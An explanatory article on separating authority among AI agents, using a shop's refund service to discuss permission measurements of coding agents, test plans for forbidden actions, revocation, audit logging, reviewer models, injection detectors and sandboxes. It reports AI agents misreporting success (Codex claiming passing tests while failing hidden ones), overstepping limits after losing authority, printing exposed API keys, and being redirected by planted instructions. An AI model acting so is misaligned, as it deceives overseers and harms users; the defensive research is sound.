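Chen and colleagues applied AuthorityLens to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. Their list, Agent-599, contains 599 outcomes in 46 categories, from reading a file of passwords to deploying software. They examined the source code of specific versions and carried out the operations in test environments with made-up credentials. When an operation needed approval from a person or a reviewing model, the researchers supplied it. They did this for 13 configurations, or 7,787 combinations of outcome and configuration.

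The table shows nine of the 13. It leaves out Gemini's "Auto-edit" mode, with and without model review, and its "Yolo" and "Plan" modes with model review. Codex's "Ask" and "Auto" modes share a row, as do OpenCode's "Build" and "Plan".

| Configuration | Reachable outcomes | m̄ | Main agent's score | Highest sub-agent score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex Ask or Auto | 597 | 1.467 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
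| Codex Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 552 | 1.857 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Gemini Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Plan | 76 | 1.092 | 0.121 | 0.115 |

In Codex's Ask mode, the user approves certain requests. The main agent can bring about 318 or so of 599 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user. Counting the latter as half, its score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764. Its sub-agents have the same permissions and the same score. Full Access removes the approvals, so the main agent and every sub-agent can bring about all 599 outcomes alone. The whole system can bring about only two more outcomes than before, so a measure of the system's total reach would barely change.

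Codex's sub-agents clearly replicate authority, because they duplicate the main agent's power and no outcome requires more participants than before. Authority separation instead reduces the original agent's power. In Gemini's Yolo mode, which asks the user to confirm almost nothing, the main agent scores 0.916. When the user turns on model review, a second model has to approve nearly every action. The main agent's score then falls to 0.468, the reviewer scores 0.450, and m̄ rises from 1.013 to 1.993. The number of reachable outcomes stays at 552, and the main agent can still bring about 11 of them alone because they finish before the review.

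The main agent in OpenCode's Plan mode cannot use the ordinary file editor, but Plan still reaches the same 537 outcomes as Build, and a single agent can bring about each one. The main agent keeps its shell and can start a sub-agent that has the editor. Even the sub-agent meant for exploring code scores 0.896. Gemini's Plan mode also removes the shell, which cuts the reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. A reviewer of the refund service should therefore give little weight to a mode's name and check whether any agent has a general shell.

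Narrow tool lists did limit some sub-agents. Gemini's Investigator, which can only read and search files, scores 0.115 without model review, and Gemini's help agent scores 0. The refund service's reader is more like these agents than like a Codex sub-agent.

A reviewer may also be able to act by itself. In Codex's Auto mode, a model called Guardian approves requests in place of the user. It is labelled read-only in its settings, but that restriction applies only to files. Guardian could bring about 134 outcomes by itself, including 104 reads and a few changes, such as undoing unsaved work in an open database connection. Its score is (134 + 279/2)/599 = 0.457. If the shop adds a model to review refunds, the engineers should include it in the test.

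The study also found that checks on single requests can be avoided where no sandbox limits what an admitted command can reach.

None of the 13 configurations has a spawn-only orchestrator, and no outcome on the list requires a sub-agent's parent to take part. All the separation Chen and colleagues measured came from a user or a reviewing model. The study is therefore good evidence that adding sub-agents does not by itself create separation, but it does not test whether the strong form works.

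### How far to trust the scores

AuthorityLens measures which outcomes are possible, including ones that may be unlikely or harmless. It weights every outcome equally, so reading a directory counts as much as wiping a disk. Chen and colleagues chose the 599 outcomes themselves, and 586 of them concern Linux. The results apply only to the August 2026 versions they examined. Google has announced that it is moving Gemini CLI's consumer users to another tool, Antigravity CLI, although Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, notes that customers with paid API keys can still use Gemini CLI.

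The evaluator may overlook a route to an outcome. Discovering another route can make an outcome reachable or reduce the number of principals it needs, but can't make it unreachable or increase that number. The measured v is therefore a lower bound, and the measured group size for each outcome is an upper bound. Individual scores can change in either direction. In the refund example, discovering the shell raises the orchestrator's score and lowers the payer's.

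A more serious weakness for the refund service is that AuthorityLens counts every necessary participant equally, even one that exercises no judgement. A person who approves everything adds as much to m̄ as a person who studies each request. A payer that carries out every valid task without independently checking it also counts as a second principal. The measure can show that the orchestrator needs a payer, but the shop also has to find out when the payer or the issuer will refuse.

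### Preparing the test

The refund service's engineers can turn the method into a test with six steps:

1. List the outcomes the service should allow and those it should forbid, with the principals that each allowed outcome should need.
2. Try each forbidden action directly.
3. Try it through a new sub-agent.
4. Try it through an old sub-agent.
5. Try it after a permission change.
6. Choose one completed action and reconstruct it from the log.

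The engineers should include allowed actions in every round of testing, because a service that refused everything would pass a test of only forbidden ones. *Bounded Agents* tested its checks on 99 delegation chains of two to eight handoffs. The action was supposed to succeed in 23 chains and fail in the other 76, and all 99 came out as expected. For the refund service, the allowed actions would include an ordinary 60-dollar refund on order 4417.

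Waiting for a model to misbehave is a poor way to test a boundary. Dhuri gave three coding agents tasks that tempted them to break rules, such as by visiting a forbidden web address or taking a destructive shortcut. A gate blocked and logged forbidden requests. The agents attempted them in only 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, and all five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. If attempts occurred independently at that rate, ten steps would contain none about 56% of the time, since (85/90)¹⁰ ≈ 0.56. It is therefore better to replace the model with a script that sends each forbidden request on purpose. Runs with real models can follow, using the 600 ready-made tasks without attackers from Xu and colleagues.

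Engineers should judge whether the separation holds from records that the agents cannot change. In 11 of 36 steps in Dhuri's study, Codex reported that it had finished and that all tests passed, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests. Codex's own tests did pass. For the refund service, the engineers should use a copy of the payment service with imaginary money and count the refunds in that copy's records, whatever the payer or orchestrator reports.

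Mistakes in the test can hide a fault or create one. Dhuri tested whether a file of written rules changed what agents did at the boundaries. At three of the four boundaries, a scripting error left the gate on in runs with and without the file, so the study could not show whether the file alone made a difference there. The test software also left API keys for four companies where every agent could read them, and one agent printed them all. In three other runs, agents listed the programs on the machine and could see that a gate was running. The refund engineers can guard against a faulty test by turning off one protection and checking that the matching forbidden action then succeeds. They should also search the agents' environment for test credentials before they start.

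### Trying the forbidden actions by four routes

The table gives the main attempts and the results the engineers should expect.

| Route | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The orchestrator's model writes a refund request | The harness has no tool to run it |
| Direct | The orchestrator's software sends its own credential to the payment service | The payment service refuses |
| New sub-agent | A payer started for a 60-dollar refund requests 200 dollars | The payment service refuses |
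| New sub-agent | A mailer requests a refund | The harness has no tool, and the payment service rejects the mailer's credential |
| New sub-agent | Two payers request the same refund at the same moment | The customer receives one refund |
| Old sub-agent | A finished payer sends its credential again | The payment service refuses |
| Permission change | Staff cancel the task just before the payer sends its request | The payment service refuses |

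The engineers need both direct attempts because they test different protections. A missing tool stops the orchestrator's model from calling the payment service, but software on the same machine might still reach it. The engineers should also try to produce each forbidden result in every other way the agent's tools allow. For example, OpenCode's Plan mode would pass a test of its file editor but fail a test that checks whether a file changes. These attempts should expose any remaining shell access or other configuration leak described earlier.

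To test the route through a new sub-agent, the script asks the orchestrator's harness for each permitted kind of sub-agent and for some that are not permitted. It then has every sub-agent attempt the others' actions. A sub-agent that makes payments should also try to work without a task record, since being able to do so would let it act alone.

Two sub-agents can together exceed a limit that each of them respects. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to make only one purchase but delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item. Checking each agent separately would approve both purchases. The remedy is to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

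The refund service has the same problem with its running total. Suppose 100 dollars remain in the day's total and two payers each request 80 dollars. If the issuer checks both requests before it records either, it approves 160 dollars. The test should send both requests at the same time and pass only if exactly one refund goes through. The engineers need to repeat it many times, because a faulty system will often handle the requests one after the other by chance.

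To test whether an old sub-agent can still issue refunds, the script should keep three payers running after they should have ended: one that has finished its refund, one that has received a stop order, and one whose orchestrator has shut down. Each then tries to use its old credential or start a new refund. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, especially after handoffs, delays and retries, so the payment service should refuse all three.

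Replacing a sub-agent needs a separate test. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes a system that withdraws one agent's grant and brings in a successor without giving it a new grant. The system must refuse the successor's actions until it has fresh authority, but must also keep track of the earlier agent's commitments. In the refund service, payer-732 might receive a copy of payer-731's task after staff cancel payer-731. That copy alone should not let payer-732 pay. The log should still show that the shop promised the customer 80 dollars, so that somebody can fulfil the promise properly.

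Agents often fail to notice that their authority has changed. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a GPT model completed an action without authority in 25 of 36 unprotected runs where ownership of the task changed partway through. When given a tool for checking the current status, it used the tool after the change in 34 runs and completed the action in only 2. The other models checked in at most half of their runs, and their behaviour changed little. If the payment service checks authority itself, the protection does not depend on which model the shop uses.

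The correct result of cancelling the refund depends on how far it has progressed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) examines whether any agent or unfinished work that started under a withdrawn grant can still produce a protected effect. The engineers can test this by pausing the refund at four points and cancelling it at each one.

| When staff cancel | Expected result |
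|---|---|
| Before the issuer creates the credential | The issuer refuses to create it |
| After it creates the credential, before the payer's request | The payment service refuses the request |
| After the payer's request, before the reply | The log marks the result as unknown, and nobody pays again until staff check |
| After the payment | The refund stands, and the log shows that it came before the cancellation |

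Besides testing cancellation, the engineers should lower the payer's limit from 200 to 50 dollars while an 80-dollar refund is waiting and, while a payer is running, remove the orchestrator's right to start payers. In such cases, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* requires the system to refuse the request before it leaves, reserve no money, and record the refusal.

If the issuer cannot reach the order records, it should hold the refund, with a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. If a refund needs a person's approval, the approval should start a new check. Otherwise, at noon a person might approve a refund that another payer had already issued at eleven.

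A test attempt that unexpectedly succeeds adds a minimal group to the calculation. If a payer can issue a refund without a task record, the group size for that outcome drops from 2 to 1. A refused attempt is weaker evidence because it shows only that one route failed. To conclude that an outcome cannot be reached, the engineers also have to check every agent's tools, credentials and network connections to rule out the remaining routes, as Chen and colleagues did with source code.

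### Reconstructing one refund from the log

In the last step, an engineer picks a refund from the payment service's records, because picking from the agents' log would miss any refund that was never logged there. A colleague who did not run the test then has to use that log to trace the payment back through the payer and the orchestrator to the customer's message. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses the term "attribution gap" for calls where every agent had a valid identity but nobody can connect the call to a task that a person authorized.

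Ordinary logs can leave this gap even when they are complete. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that nobody can work out from such logs which delegation an action belonged to. In their example, one agent carries out six actions, such as reading a document and posting a message, under two overlapping delegations. Sorting the actions by tool divides them between the delegations one way, and sorting them by trace, a label that follows a chain of software calls, divides them another way. Both divisions fit the log equally well because it never recorded the delegation. There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide six actions between two delegations if each has at least one action.

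A session number does not solve the problem. One delegation can run over several sessions if an agent retries a job, and sub-agents may have sessions of their own. Mishra and Sharad instead require seven fields in every entry:

- the time
- a number for the event
- a number for the delegation
- the person or service that delegated the work
- the agent
- the tool
- the kind of action

When an agent starts another, the new delegation must also record its parent. Trusted software should create the delegation numbers, since a compromised agent could otherwise attribute its actions to someone else's task. In the refund service, the issuer could give each customer message a delegation number and attach that number to the credentials of the reader, payer and mailer.

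Mishra and Sharad measured how much was lost without such numbers in a simulation with 100,000 agents. Sorting by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when the work was spread over several tools, and 4% when agents retried often. When agents spawned other agents, the median was 100%, but only because the simulation happened to keep each delegation in a single trace. The proposed fields recovered every action they covered, which follows from their design. They added 247 bytes to each entry and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls in a small trial. Actions that bypass the logging software still do not appear in the logs, which is another reason to start from the payment service's records.

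Once the refund has been reconstructed, the colleague checks it against the shop's rules. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) allows three verdicts: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the log has too little information to decide. Suppose the rule is that no refund may exceed the price of the order. If the log contains the 80-dollar refund but not the price, nobody can tell from the log whether the refund complied, however many other entries it has. The engineers should count an undecidable result as a failed test and add the missing field to the log.

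The log also has to show whether the authority was valid when the payer used it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) says a reviewer should be able to detect outdated authority and judge whether several actions together stayed within the rules. For the refund, the log therefore has to record the policy version, the credential's issue and expiry times, and the running total at the moment of payment.

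The log should also record refused attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that had its first email blocked by a policy check, then changed the text, got a person's approval and sent it. If the log contained only the final email, it would look like an ordinary message. In the refund service, if a payer asks for 200 dollars, is refused and then asks for 80, the log should contain both requests.

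One successful reconstruction shows that the log can work, but not how often. Nian and colleagues suggest measuring the share of actions for which the whole chain of responsibility can be recovered. If the colleague can trace 47 of 50 randomly chosen refunds, the share is 94%, and the other three need an explanation. They also rank logs by how well they resist tampering, starting with those that someone could change without leaving a trace. An append-only log prevents deletion, a hash-chained log also reveals edits, and a signed log lets an outsider verify it without trusting the shop's system. In their trial, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

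## Weighing the cost against other safeguards

Separation makes even a simple refund slower and more expensive. For the broken lamp, an agent with every tool needs about four model calls, one each to request the order lookup, the refund and the email, and one to finish. A spawn-only orchestrator also needs four, to start three sub-agents and finish. Each sub-agent then needs at least two, one to use its tool and one to report, so the total is at least ten. The sub-agents can't run in parallel to save time, because the payer needs the reader's result and the mailer needs the payer's.

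### What separation costs

Nobody appears to have compared a spawn-only orchestrator directly with a single agent, but two experiments come close. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with an orchestrator and three sub-agents on six sets of tasks, using up to nine models. Both had the same tools and total computing budget. The orchestrator's team took an average of 27.7 turns per task and the single agent 7.2. Their success rates were almost equal, at 46.3% and 46.6%, but the results varied greatly between types of task.

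| Type of task | Success, single agent | Success, orchestrator and three sub-agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis improved because the sub-agents could study news, company filings and operations separately. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the one before, as in a refund. The bug-fixing and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per model, so small differences are weak evidence. Three newer models did better at web research with an orchestrator (44–48%) than alone (34–45%). Kim and colleagues do not specify whether the orchestrator could use tools itself.

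IsolateGPT is closer to the strong form of separation. Its planning model assigns parts of a task to workers, each with its own model and one isolated tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared IsolateGPT with an unprotected single agent on everyday tasks.

| Tools needed | Correct tool calls, single agent | Correct tool calls, IsolateGPT | Time, single agent | Time, IsolateGPT |
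|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 70.3% | 54.0% | 10.8 s | 22.0 s |
| Two | 79.3% | 37.3% | 10.4 s | 34.1 s |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 37.3% | 15.5 s | 64.4 s |

Some of this loss came from false alarms, since IsolateGPT flagged 18.3% of the harmless two-tool tasks as attacks. Ji and colleagues were also testing a rival system of their own. Even so, a slowdown of two to four times is plausible for any design where a planner waits for workers that make their own model calls.

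Splitting a task among agents does not always use more tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, mainly because the single agents had the most text-heavy tasks. The multi-agent runs still took the longest. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that structured coordination limits the overhead of adding agents, which favours one orchestrator with fixed roles over agents that all exchange messages with each other.

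The evidence on lost context is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that teams with an orchestrator failed to use earlier information at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2% for the baseline, because the orchestrator combined the workers' findings. Xu and colleagues found that users' limits often disappeared as supervisors passed tasks down. An orchestrator may therefore collect facts well but still lose a condition such as "wait for approval".

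CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, caused a smaller drop in performance. Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with CaMeL and 84% without it. When Peters-Gill and colleagues extended CaMeL to several agents in 2026, they first had to add a full description of the data each tool returns, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any results. They consider this a modest task that developers do once for each set of tools.

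### One agent with fewer tools

The simplest alternative is to keep a single agent and remove its most dangerous tools. Eisenach and colleagues measured how much less work an agent completes without those tools in L3M, using 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0.0. In each task, an agent receives an instruction and a computer environment, and tests then check the final state of that environment. Every configuration used Claude Opus 5, with three attempts per task and a limit of 75 minutes.

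In the low-risk configurations, the agent had no shell. L3M could undo the effects of each remaining tool, or a person had limited the tool's reach in advance, for example to certain websites. The last three columns are averages for successful attempts.

| Configuration | Tasks solved in three attempts | Model calls | Tokens, millions | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, no permission checks | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 | 24.6 |
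| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 | 25.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputed commands approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 | 30.4 |
| L3M with a shell, reviewed, disputed commands refused | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 | 28.1 |
| L3M, low-risk tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 | 21.6 |
| The same, without programs the agent wrote for itself | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 | 24.5 |

With only low-risk tools, L3M solved about two thirds as many tasks as it did with a shell and had 53% as many successful attempts (18 against 34). Claude Code's lead over L3M does not measure the effect of restricted permissions, because Claude Code's shell could reach the network and Eisenach and colleagues had not yet tuned L3M for efficiency.

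A general coding agent loses a lot of useful work without a shell. A refund agent loses nothing, since it only needs to look up orders, issue refunds and send email. It still needs the refund tool, but engineers can restrict that tool's input to an order number.

A single agent also avoids the handoffs that caused problems in Xu and colleagues' tests. But the model that reads the customer's message can also call the refund tool directly, so preventing improper refunds depends on the checks behind that tool.

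### Approval by a second model or a person

L3M can also have a second model review each shell command, as it did in two of the configurations above. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the command and the agent's reason for it, and judges whether the command is safe. The agent can then keep the command, switch to a safer tool or withdraw. If it keeps a command the reviewer considers risky, it sends a defence and the reviewer judges again. A person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree.

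Shell commands made up about a quarter of all tool calls. The reviewer eventually accepted about 90% of these commands. The agent switched to a safer tool for about 6% and withdrew 2%, and 2.4% ended in a dispute. A person would therefore have had to decide on 0.251 × 0.024 ≈ 0.6% of all tool calls, which is far less tiring than approving every command.

Each reviewed command added about 2.6 model calls and a median of 8.6 seconds. Eisenach and colleagues report roughly 85% more calls and 50% more tokens per attempt overall. The differences in success were too small to be meaningful with 37 tasks. The test measured the added calls, tokens and time, but not how many attacks review would stop.

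In the refund service, a reviewer might notice that 200 dollars is too much for a 60-dollar lamp, an error that separation alone would not catch. However, Eisenach and colleagues warn that the agent's written reason can leave out where a value came from. If planted text has led the agent to conclude that the shop owes 200 dollars, the agent may present that figure to the reviewer as a fact. A reviewer, like a payer, can add a second approval, as Gemini CLI's reviewer does for nearly every action, but the agent keeps its tools and can use them whenever the reviewer wrongly approves an action.

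A model can also screen incoming text for planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested one such detector, PIGuard, with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed set, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time. Searching outgoing text for secrets, as in *DelegateGuard*'s tests, can block even more legitimate work.

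A human approver can catch a false story that fits every rule, which neither separation nor a gate can do, but the customer has to wait for the approval.

### Sandboxes and rules on every call

A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. Unlike separation, it would stop a compromised reader with a shell from installing a program that starts at every login. But a refund goes through a tool that the shop has connected to the payment system, and a sandbox that allows this connection also allows a 200-dollar refund on the lamp.

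A system outside the agents can check that request. SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, records how information moves between users, agents and tools during a task, and checks that path against a set of rules before each tool call. The developer labels every tool by the type of action it performs, its sensitivity and whether its output is trustworthy. One rule blocks a sensitive action if the path already includes unverified text from outside.

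The rules also cover weak agents that ask stronger ones to act. In Ji and colleagues' example, a web-browsing agent from an unverified source tells a smart-lock agent to open the front door. SEAgent blocks the request because the path to the lock began with the unverified agent. The researchers tested this type of attack only as a case study.

SEAgent stopped every attack in two larger tests, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. Against an unprotected agent, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. On the everyday tasks in the earlier table, SEAgent made 67.9–74.7% of tool calls correctly, about the same as the single agent. It did not slow work much, taking 9 to 13 seconds. It blocked no harmless tasks that needed one or two tools, and about 5% of those that needed more. In separate tests with several agents, its decision engine took three to six milliseconds per check, but the researchers had turned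 off the rules because the tools were simulated, so those tests did not measure false alarms.

The sample rules would need changes to suit the refund service. If customers' messages arrive through a tool that the shop labels as unverified, the first rule would block every refund, because a customer's message always precedes a refund. The shop would have to add an exception or relabel the messages. Ji and colleagues suggest relabelling Wikipedia as trusted to prevent their own false alarms, which came from a Wikipedia tool. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would also open a route for attackers.

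SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule. Withholding a tool blocks the action by default, so an orchestrator without a refund tool cannot issue refunds even if nobody wrote a rule about them.

| Safeguard | What it can stop that separation alone does not | What separation stops that it alone does not |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with few permissions | Limits lost when agents hand on a task | Direct use of the refund tool by the model that reads the message |
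| Approval by a person | A false story that fits every rule | Direct refunds that the person approves without looking |
| Review by a second model | A refund that is clearly too large | Direct refunds when planted text misleads both models |
| Sandbox | Damage to files, and connections to unapproved addresses | Direct use of a refund tool that the sandbox allows |
| Rules on every call | Wrong amounts, and refunds on other people's orders | Direct actions that no rule covers |

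For the refund service, the payment system's own checks on the customer, the price and earlier refunds should come first, because they work whether or not a misled agent has the refund tool. Separation adds a second barrier in case one of those checks is missing or faulty.

### The case against separating

For small or sequential tasks, extra agents can make the result worse. In one of Kim and colleagues' planning tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The orchestrator's team used separate agents to research the recipe, check the materials and craft the item. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and coordinating them used up computing that the team needed for the task. Anthropic likewise recommends a single session or ordinary sub-agents over a team for sequential work.

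Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding was that extra agents brought little or no improvement once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a set of tasks. As models improve, a single agent will pass that point on more sets of tasks, so safety alone will increasingly have to justify the cost of separation. It can for refunds, where one bad payment may cost more than thousands of extra model calls. If the steps never change, the engineers can replace the orchestrator with an ordinary program that calls the reader, the payer and the mailer in order. This avoids the orchestrator's model calls, and no message can make the program change the order.

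Another objection is that sub-agents often share one model and therefore its weaknesses. Using different models can reduce this risk but may lower the quality of the work. In a small web-research test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model.

This objection is right about using a payer as a second opinion, but withholding tools and narrowing credentials limits what agents can do even when every model makes the same mistake. A payer that receives only an order number and an amount does not need a language model. Engineers can use a short program instead, which costs less and cannot follow planted instructions.

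The issuer is a more serious concern, because every sub-agent depends on it and a mistake there can let attackers in or stop the whole service. One unnecessary outside address in the initial permissions let most attacks past *DelegateGuard*. Three other mistakes that its designers tested, such as leaving out permission to send data, blocked every legitimate task.

However, a single agent with every tool is already a point of failure, and it reads strangers' messages. An issuer can be a small program that reads only fixed fields and the shop's records, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a language model. A second person should confirm any change that adds a destination or raises a limit. If the issuer stops working, refunds should wait.

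### Three questions before choosing

*Does the orchestrator read untrusted text, including text passed on in a sub-agent's report?* When Ji and colleagues planted instructions in stored documents, the attacks succeeded in 43–55% of cases if IsolateGPT's planner read the documents and in 3–6% if only a worker did. If no untrusted text can reach the orchestrator, the main remaining risk is ordinary error, and one agent with few permissions is usually enough.

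*Can the action be undone?* L3M can restore an edited file from a saved copy, but it cannot recall anything that has left the computer, such as a web request, a refund, an email or leaked private data. An agent that only edits files in a sandbox without network access can often work alone, with a person checking the result before anyone uses it.

An attacker has less room when a sub-agent's task can be stated in fixed fields than when the request leaves choices open. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

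Fixed fields are not enough unless software also checks their values. Ji and colleagues showed this with a case in which a homeowner asked an agent protected by CaMeL to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Planted text in the message replaced the ID, so the agent followed the correct plan but gave access to the wrong person. Checking the ID against a list of family members' IDs that no message could change would have prevented this.

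| Untrusted text? | Can be undone? | Fixed fields? | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Either | One agent with few permissions |
| No | No | Either | One agent with few permissions, and rules on every action that cannot be undone |
| Yes | Yes | Either | One agent in a sandbox without network access, with saved copies |
| Yes | No | Yes | A spawn-only orchestrator, with an outside issuer that checks the values |
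| Yes | No | No | An agent that prepares drafts, and a person who approves each action |

The engineers should answer the questions for each action, because one service can need several arrangements. In the refund service, the payer fits the fourth row, since an order number and an amount describe its whole task. A mailer that writes its own messages fits the fifth, and having a person read every email would be slow. If the shop writes a few standard emails in advance and the mailer fills in only the order number and amount, the mailer fits the fourth row too.
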